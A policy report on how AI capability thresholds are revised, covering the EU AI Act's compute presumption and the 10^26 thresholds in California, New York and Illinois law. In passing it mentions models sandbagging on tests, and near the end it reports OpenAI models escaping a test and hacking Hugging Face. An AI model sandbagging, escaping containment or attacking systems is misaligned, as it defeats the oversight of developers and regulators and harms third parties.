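# Automatic indexing versus body-decided revision of AI capability thresholds

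## Why AI thresholds need revising, and the two ways to do it

Laws on artificial intelligence often use a numerical threshold to settle whom they apply to. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A 2023 United States executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used a threshold ten times higher. Export controls on computer chips and several proposals for an international AI treaty also use thresholds. AI changes so fast that a threshold that covers the right models one year may cover the wrong ones two years later, so whoever writes the rule also has to decide how the threshold will change.

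There are two basic ways to revise a threshold. Under automatic indexing, the rule's drafters write a formula in advance, and the threshold then follows some measured quantity (the index) with no new decision. Pensions that rise with consumer prices work like this. Under body-decided revision, an agency, a panel of experts, a legislature or a conference of a treaty's member states has to make a decision each time. Many arrangements mix the two.

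### What a threshold does

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to cases where a quantity of interest exceeds a set value. Thresholds are meant to limit burdensome duties to the few cases that seem to warrant them. They are somewhat arbitrary, because risk mostly rises smoothly rather than jumping at the set value, and because a threshold has to use a measurable quantity even where the danger itself can't be measured.

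A regulator could set a threshold on a developer's headcount or revenue, or on a model's training cost, test results or number of users. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts the main options by how closely they track harm. A risk threshold limits the estimated harm directly, as when American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, and a compute threshold is based only on the amount of computation used to train it. Measures closer to harm are harder to take reliably, and estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a legal duty.

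### Why regulators count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take roughly 53,000 such chips. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting that much computing power cost about $7 million in 2024, and that 10^26 FLOP would cost ten times as much, excluding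 staff and experiments.

The main advantage of training compute as a measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Companies already do this calculation because large training runs are expensive. A law can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft, whereas a test score would be available too late for that. Companies that rent out computing power could also confirm the figure from their own records without seeing how the model works.

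Training compute is more loosely connected to danger. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in which more training compute lowers a model's loss, meaning that its predictions have smaller errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler stress that none of these links is tight and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They want it to serve as a first filter that determines who must notify the regulator and test their models. The test results would then determine which safeguards a model needs. A threshold set too low for this filter adds expense and paperwork, while one set too high could leave risky models unexamined.

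A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. MMLU, a well-known one, consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Post-training is the work developers do on a model after the main training run, such as training it further on particular tasks or teaching it to use software tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although the extra training usually used only about 1% of the compute of the main run. So a model can become much more capable while its FLOP count hardly rises. The 1% figure dates from 2024, and post-training has since become more important with models trained to reason at length before answering.

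### Why the number goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. It improves as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data, but nobody knows precisely how fast. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and estimates that the compute needed halves every two months.

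The uncertainty matters for anyone setting a threshold. Suppose a regulator chooses 10^26 FLOP, and that is exactly the right level at the time. Two years later, the same capability needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP if efficiency each year doubles, 10^24 if it grows tenfold, and 4 × 10^22 if it grows fiftyfold. The first figure is more than 600 times the last, and all three fit within one expert's 80% range.

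Efficiency may not improve at a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations from 2012 to 2023 to try to reproduce an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold over that period. At small scales, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the remainder seems to come from methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If so, small developers have gained less than the earlier estimate implies, and a threshold that fell at the estimated rate would end up catching models weaker than the ones it was meant for. However, the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so the comparison with large models relies on extrapolation.

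These are all reasons to lower a threshold over time, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler use an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, so more developers, including smaller ones, can afford to train models above a fixed threshold. The number of models above a fixed threshold is growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Two models had crossed 10^26 FLOP by April 2025, and they forecast 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI separately projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

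Cheap chips explain only part of that growth. In the projection Kumar and Manning rely on most, the compute devoted to AI grows 3.4-fold a year, which is the product of better chips (1.65), more chips (1.35) and a larger share of chips doing AI work (1.5). They also count models rather than companies. If the same five companies released thirty more models, the regulator would have more work, but no start-up would face an added burden.

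Heim and Koessler describe the result as a possible dilemma. If regulators lower the threshold in step with efficiency, it continues to track the same level of capability, but start-ups and university groups become subject to its duties, and oversight becomes expensive. If regulators raise it to keep the number of regulated developers small, increasingly capable models escape attention. Better algorithms may change how dangerous a model at a given FLOP count is, whereas cheaper chips only change who can afford to build it. A regulator who raises the threshold because compute has become cheap therefore accepts more risk in exchange for less work. That may be sensible, but the regulator should make this trade-off deliberately.

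Heim and Koessler argue that other factors also affect where a threshold should be. Regulators set today's thresholds largely out of caution, because they do not know which models are dangerous. If models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, it should rise. Society may also get better at coping with the risks. AI may help those who defend computer networks more than those who attack them, hostile groups may become fewer or weaker, and institutions may learn to handle failures. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler treat the growth of algorithmic efficiency as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. A formula based on efficiency alone would keep the threshold at the same level of capability, but capability is only one part of risk.

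How much weight to give the burden on small developers depends on what the threshold triggers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a ban on training above a certain amount of compute, as part of an international agreement. He argues that the threshold must be lowered if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. If efficiency keeps improving, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train such a model, and then no compute threshold would work.

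Changing a threshold's number is not enough to address some changes in AI. A developer can often get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem during inference, which is the running of the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute thresholds and found that none attaches any duty to inference. Changing the limit on training would not close that gap, so the rule has to measure something else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accordingly calls for mechanisms that can replace the measure as well as the value.

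### A formula or a body

Heim and Koessler distinguish a fixed threshold that regulators must update from a dynamic one that changes automatically according to a rule. Both the AI Act and the 2023 executive order set fixed thresholds. Heim and Koessler suggest, as an example of a dynamic threshold, one equal to the compute of the largest model so far, or to a tenth of it. Such a relative threshold would keep the number of covered models fairly steady. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028 for a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run. Another variant counts compute at the efficiency of a base year, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens to adjusting prices for inflation. Heim and Koessler add that regulators should be able to change even a dynamic threshold, since no formula can anticipate what people will learn about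 which models are risky.

Economists have had a similar argument over monetary policy. Until 1977, as the economist Stanley Fischer recounts, discretion seemed better almost by definition, because a policymaker who was free to choose could always do what a good rule would have required. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that this overlooks how people act on what they expect the policymaker to do later. In their example, nobody ought to build houses on a flood plain, and nobody would if the government could commit itself never to put up dams there. But people know that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. Similarly, a developer who expects the regulator to raise a limit as soon as enough models have crossed it has little reason to stay below it. A rule binds the decider and lets others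 plan. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, so that any departure would be obvious, with perhaps a two-year delay before a new rule took effect. For a fixed compute threshold, a two-year delay would mean an error of between 4-fold and 2,500-fold, on the Epoch essay's range. Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even for a policymaker who understands the effects of every action. AI regulators understand far less than that, which is the best reason for giving them discretion, since they can use information that the author of a formula did not have.

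Discretion to revise a threshold is useful only if the body that holds it acts in time. Heim and Koessler thought that the American government should check its threshold at least every couple of months, which is far quicker than ordinary rulemaking. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes ways to speed up rulemaking, such as Congress allowing an agency to issue a rule first and take public comments afterwards. The article also cites a study that found American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

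### Three tests

We can compare particular thresholds and their methods of revision by how easily someone can manipulate them, how well industry can predict them, and how they respond to unexpected developments.

Companies can manipulate the measurement behind a threshold or influence how the threshold is set. Compute is fairly hard to manipulate, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods generally gets a weaker model. Test scores are easier to manipulate, since a company can train a model to do badly on a known test, or a model may underperform on its own, which researchers call sandbagging. But developers can also get around a compute threshold, for example by starting from an existing model or reusing its parts, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it examined all rely on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent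 technical check. A body that revises the threshold is open to lobbying at every revision, while a formula concentrates the lobbying in the period when legislators write it. A formula can also create a new weak point, because if the threshold depends on the largest training run, one company's reported figure moves it for everybody.

Predictability means that a developer planning a model can tell in advance whether the rule will cover it. A fixed number is predictable until someone changes it, and then predictability depends largely on how much notice developers get. A formula is only as predictable as its index. Developers can forecast an index of chip prices because those prices follow a fairly regular trend, but an index based on the size of training runs is harder to forecast because competitors keep their next runs secret.

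The test of surprise covers both progress that is faster than expected and progress of an unexpected kind. A good index adjusts to faster progress without a meeting. Unexpected kinds of progress are harder for a formula to capture because it includes only what it was designed to measure, but a body can respond to them if it has the information and the will. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between training compute and risk to be gradual. In February 2026 the Epoch AI essay reported that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so a threshold tied to the largest training run would hardly have moved.

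## The European Union's compute threshold and the Commission's power to change it

The AI Act relies on body-decided revision. EU legislators set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the law and gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to change it. The Commission's published text of the Act still had the original number in late November 2026, although the threshold is meant to identify the world's most advanced models and that group changes every few months.

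### How the Act classifies a model

General-purpose models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act's strictest rules for them apply to those with "systemic risk", whose developers must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant effect on the EU market because the model reaches many people or could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The same article defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

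This legal standard rises as the most advanced models improve, without anyone amending it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in 2023, but a model of equal ability released in December 2026 would be far behind the best and would not meet the definition. Developers can't check a planned model against this standard because it depends on what their competitors will have released by then. The definition also doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced. Article 51 therefore adds a compute threshold that developers can check their models against and that stays the same until somebody changes it. If a model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.

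Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, describes 10^25 as an initial threshold that is expected to change with technology. The compute counted toward it includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a computer). A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by moving work from the main run to the other stages.

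Under Article 52, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the standard, or after learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers should usually know before training ends, since they have to reserve the computing power well in advance. The duty to notify covers any model with high-impact capabilities, including one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. But the developer of a model below that threshold may have no way of knowing that it qualifies, because the Act doesn't specify a test score for deciding this.

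A developer above the threshold may argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects those arguments to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the Commission finds the arguments unconvincing, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

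The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above it. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related figures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
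- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

The annex assigns no weights to these criteria. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 offers this only for designated models, and has no explicit procedure for removing the classification from a model that was at the frontier when its developer notified the Commission but has since fallen behind.

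A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also warn the Commission about individual models. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Article 18 of the Commission's 2025 rules for the panel requires at least a simple majority of members to vote for an alert, which is 31 of the 60. The Commission may then investigate or designate the model, but does not have to do either. The panel has no vote on the 10^25 threshold itself.

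### How the Commission can change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission is to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments, and it also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators. Pinsent Masons reads the article as creating a legal duty to update the threshold, but the article sets no deadline or review interval, and no test of when an update is necessary. By contrast, the Commission has to review the Act's list of high-risk uses of AI every year, according to its answers to common questions. As noted earlier, American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for review.

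The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a measure that alters non-essential parts of an EU law without a new round of legislation. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. Either institution can block the act by objecting within three months, but neither can rewrite it. Either can also extend the objection period by another three months. If both tell the Commission before the period ends that they won't object, the act takes effect sooner.

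A delegated act adopted on 5 December 2026 would therefore normally take effect in March 2027, or in June if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. Ordinary EU legislation is much slower. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. But Article 97 sets no time limit on the work before adoption, so the procedure can be quick only once the Commission has decided on a new threshold.

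The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time.

### Should the number rise or fall?

Article 51(3) does not specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. Of its two examples, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

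The definition of high-impact capabilities favours raising the threshold. If the threshold is meant to identify models that match the best, it has to rise as the best models improve. In its answers on *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission likewise described the purpose of an update as continuing to single out the most advanced models, and mentioned that it could change the value or add further thresholds.

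Raising the threshold to keep pace with the largest models and lowering it to track capability would already give very different results. In December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act, the largest model on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25. The threshold was a fifth of that. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. To remain at a fifth of the largest model, the threshold would have had to rise about ninefold in those 14 months, to roughly 9 × 10^25. The best guess in the Epoch AI essay discussed earlier was that the compute needed for a given capability drops tenfold a year. At that rate, the threshold would have had to fall about fifteenfold, to 7 × 10^23, to remain at the same level of capability.

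Raising the threshold would fit the definition, but it would reduce safety. If a model in 2023 could help someone attack a power grid, the arrival of better models by 2026 does not make an equally capable one less able to do so. Defences may have improved, but the definition does not take them into account. Under Recital 111, thresholds should also be strong predictors of systemic risk, and a threshold that follows the largest training runs would predict a model's rank better than its danger. The Commission has kept the threshold at 10^25, which is in effect a middle course between raising and lowering it. That may be a reasonable compromise, though there is no sign that anyone chose it for that reason.

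### What has happened since 2023

At least four models on Epoch AI's list were public or announced when negotiators reached agreement in December 2023: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The full list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models. Epoch AI names another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. The total for December 2026 must be higher, since the list leaves out more than a year of releases.

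Epoch AI describes only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Many developers no longer publish the details needed to calculate compute, so Epoch AI infers it for some models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which models the presumption covers.

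Only twelve developers made the 33 models on the list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of 25 of the models. Only two of those estimates, for Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26, the threshold used in American state laws. If the Commission had adopted that threshold in mid-2025, the presumption would have stopped applying to the other 23, including GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's newest models.

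In February 2026, the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the further rules it can make under the Act. The news service MLex saw the list, and LexisNexis summarised it in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The priorities included a review of the compute threshold. The Commission had moved the criteria for systemic risk, among other items, down the list, and it was unclear whether it would still act on them in 2026.

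Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update. Experts and EU governments had urged it to act, and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi called this an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market and still be predictable for companies. The concern about the growing number of models suggests pressure to raise the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had already concluded that regulators using a fixed threshold would have to raise it over time or cope with many more models.

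Legislators could have changed the threshold themselves that summer. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that came into force on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and amended dozens of other provisions of the Act. It changed Articles 50 and 56 but not Articles 51 to 55, which contain the rules on systemic risk. This is only weak evidence that Parliament and the Council were content with 10^25, because they had already given the Commission the task of updating it.

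The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after developers became subject to them. It can now demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risks, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission still prefers technical discussions with developers and plans to use the new powers where those discussions are not enough. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and this later deadline applies to nearly every model on Epoch AI's list.

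In late November 2026 the Commission's online text of Article 51 still gave 10^25 and mentioned no pending amendment. A delegated act had therefore probably not taken effect, though one could have been in draft or still in its objection period. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, apart from confidential information. The Commission's pages on Article 52 and the scientific panel contain no such list and no record of a model below the threshold being designated, though the Commission may have designated one without announcing it there.

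### Manipulation

A developer can avoid the presumption by training a model with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Six models on Epoch AI's list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so their developers evidently did not try hard to stay under the threshold. But they trained these models before the Commission could fine anyone, and developers may behave differently now. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, provided it learns that the model exists and is capable enough. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that models may fall under the Act even if companies never release them publicly.

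The Commission could also change which models the threshold covers, while leaving the number at 10^25, by changing its view of which operations count as training compute. It addresses training compute in an annex to its guidelines (European Commission, 2025). Guidelines do not go through the objection procedure in Article 97, so companies have good reason to lobby over the counting rules as well as the number.

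Lobbying over the threshold can take place in the Commission, the national governments and Parliament. The leading American developers have little to gain from a modest increase, since their new models would probably exceed the higher threshold too. Smaller developers have more to gain. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral trained its two listed models with 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and models of that size would fall below a threshold of 10^26. A government that wants to protect a national developer has a motive to ask for a higher threshold, even if it gives technical reasons. Those reasons may still be sound, so the Commission has to judge them on their merits. An act must also get past both Parliament and the Council, which makes it harder for any one company or country to obtain a threshold that suits it alone.

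### Predictability

So far the threshold has been easy to predict. A developer who assumed in 2024 that it would still be 10^25 in late 2026 was right. The best argument for the Commission's delay in changing it is that companies did not have to prepare for one number and then face another just as enforcement began. Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that sets out how to meet their duties, and they could work on meeting them without wondering whether the rules would still apply.

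The argument will weaken with time. Developers know that the Commission is reviewing the threshold, but not when it will act or what number it will choose. The objection period normally gives them three months' notice, which is short for a company that has already reserved computing power for a large model. Raising the threshold would do them little harm because it would only remove duties, but lowering it could bring a model under the rules in the middle of training. The Commission could reduce this problem by announcing a date for each review and giving developers longer to comply whenever it lowers the threshold, and Article 51(3) does not prevent it from doing either.

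Designation is harder to predict than the compute threshold because, apart from the figure of 10,000 business users, Annex XIII gives developers little idea of when a model below 10^25 FLOP would qualify. The Commission could make the criteria more specific by delegated act, but this appears to be the work it gave lower priority in February 2026.

### Surprise

The threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations unless the Commission changes it, even if AI progress speeds up. Until then, the presumption covers more models that are well behind the frontier and misses increasingly capable models trained with less compute. Changing the number can reduce one of these errors only by making the other worse.

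Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that the Act lets a developer rebut the presumption when its model is covered unnecessarily, and lets the Commission designate a dangerous model that the presumption misses. An outdated threshold therefore does less harm than it would in a law that relied on compute alone. The relative definition also helps a developer rebut the presumption, because it can point to far more capable models.

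But both remedies require someone to examine models one at a time, and the purpose of a numerical threshold is to avoid much of that work. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning forecast more than 100 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, so the workload would be heavy if many developers contested their classification. Designation also requires the Commission to find the model, and developers below the threshold are the least likely to notify the Commission. This remedy for dangerous models below the threshold matters more for safety than the other, but it remains largely theoretical, with no public record of a designation.

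The Commission could make both remedies easier to use by measuring capabilities more directly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) uses a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce results from a varied set of benchmarks to a simple measure of capability. The study is part of a *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* prepared for the Commission's research centre, and does not represent the Commission's position. With such a measure, the Commission could compare a model with the most advanced ones, however much compute its developer had used. Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to add this kind of indicator. Like any test score, though, it would come too late for duties that apply during training.

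The Act copes better with unexpected kinds of progress. When the Commission designates a model, it can consider the model's autonomy and access to tools, and it has confirmed that these factors can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. A formula based on training compute would miss changes in these factors. The scientific panel can also alert the Commission to new dangers. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, whether models can still be monitored, and AI systems that improve themselves. The panel can warn the AI Office about a particular model within weeks if 31 members agree, but only the Commission can turn that warning into a designation or a new threshold.

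## The compute threshold in California, New York and Illinois law

The three American states with frontier AI laws all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, which comes from a federal order that lasted fifteen months. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". Until the Secretary defined them, 10^26 applied. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule that kept this number. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule or changed the threshold.

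State legislators had already begun to copy the compute threshold in Biden's order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to that order, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois uses the same number. California's legislators changed their minds about who should update the threshold.

### Who can change the number in California

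SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. The bill would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute threshold by 1 January 2027 and every year after that (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each regulation. If the agency missed the first deadline, the 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force until it acted. The bill combined this body-decided revision with automatic indexing of its dollar amounts, which would have risen each year with California's consumer price index.

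The agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost test, which would have limited its power. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024, so $100 million bought roughly 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would therefore have brought few or no additional models under the bill, because the cost test would still have excluded models trained for less than $100 million. As chips became cheaper, $100 million would have bought more compute, and the bill would have exempted increasingly large training runs without anyone deciding that it should.

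Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. An earlier version would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power "to address opposition concerns", according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on the bill. Instead, the state's Department of Technology "shall make recommendations about whether and how to update" the definitions, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department sends its report to the legislature, which does not have to act on it.

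The statute, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, requires the department to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify who meets it. It must also follow any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes. Training compute is a simple measure and gives developers early notice, but outsiders have great difficulty verifying it.

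### The revenue test

SB 53 has a second threshold, based on revenue. A developer of a frontier model becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a frontier model, and report to the state on the risks of using such models internally. Smaller developers of frontier models only have to publish a short transparency report for each model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million during the 2025 negotiations.

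Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the revenue test's purpose in the law's opening findings, which call for tracking the frontier without "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The test includes affiliates' revenue, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the test by splitting itself up. But a laboratory that has trained an extremely capable model and not yet sold anything counts as small. The test also lags by up to a year, so a start-up whose revenue passed $500 million in March 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

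The revenue test eases the dilemma that Heim and Koessler described. California could lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, and start-ups would face only the lighter duties.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027 and use the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois definitions closely follow those in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and Illinois requires large developers to have annual independent audits. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3312, would have directed a state department to review the definitions and recommend updates, as California's law does. The Senate sent it back to committee in May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's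 *AI Safety Measures Act*.

Each state sets its threshold in its own statute, so a change in California would not change the threshold in New York or Illinois. But all three laws apply to any developer whose models are available to the state's residents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. If one state lowered its threshold, nearly every major developer would have to comply with the lower threshold.

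### Frontier models below the threshold

When SB 53 passed, the concern was that it would eventually cover too many developers. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that better computing technology and continued investment could push more models over the threshold, and presented the yearly review as the way to address this.

The opposite problem became public on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with far less. They included models that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, says he also credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. In March 2025, Willison (2025) had already quoted a writer who had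 been told by Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further the same day, writing that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If he is right, the laws could eventually fail to cover most of the models they were written for.

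The smaller Claude models remain below SB 53's compute threshold even though the law counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or other material modification. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, McCandlish clarified that his figure already included this later work. The New York and Illinois definitions are very similar, so those laws probably don't cover these models either.

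The definition does not mention compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU counts toward its threshold. Kaplan noted that developers still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and synthetic data. A company could therefore use far more than 10^26 FLOP to develop a model whose official total is well below that.

The threshold applies to models, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model above 10^26. Most of its duties concern only its models above the threshold, as the table shows for California.

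| Model's training compute | Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Risk framework, transparency report with risk summaries, incident reports |
| Above 10^26 | Revenue of $500 million or less | Short transparency report, incident reports |
| Below 10^26 | Has trained another model above 10^26 | None for this model; the law only encourages incident reports |
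| Below 10^26 | Has never trained a model above 10^26 | None, whatever its revenue |

Anthropic appears to be in the third row for most of its 2026 models. McCandlish said "most", so some may be above the threshold, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that these are the larger Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic would then still need a published framework, but it would not have to cover a frontier model trained with, say, 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

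The wording also leaves a gap when two companies share the training of a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the finished model is a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so on a plain reading neither company qualifies.

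McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had already left one incident outside the rules. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A lower compute threshold might still not have made the incident reportable. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk. Legislators narrowed some of these categories in the same round of amendments that removed the Attorney General's power.

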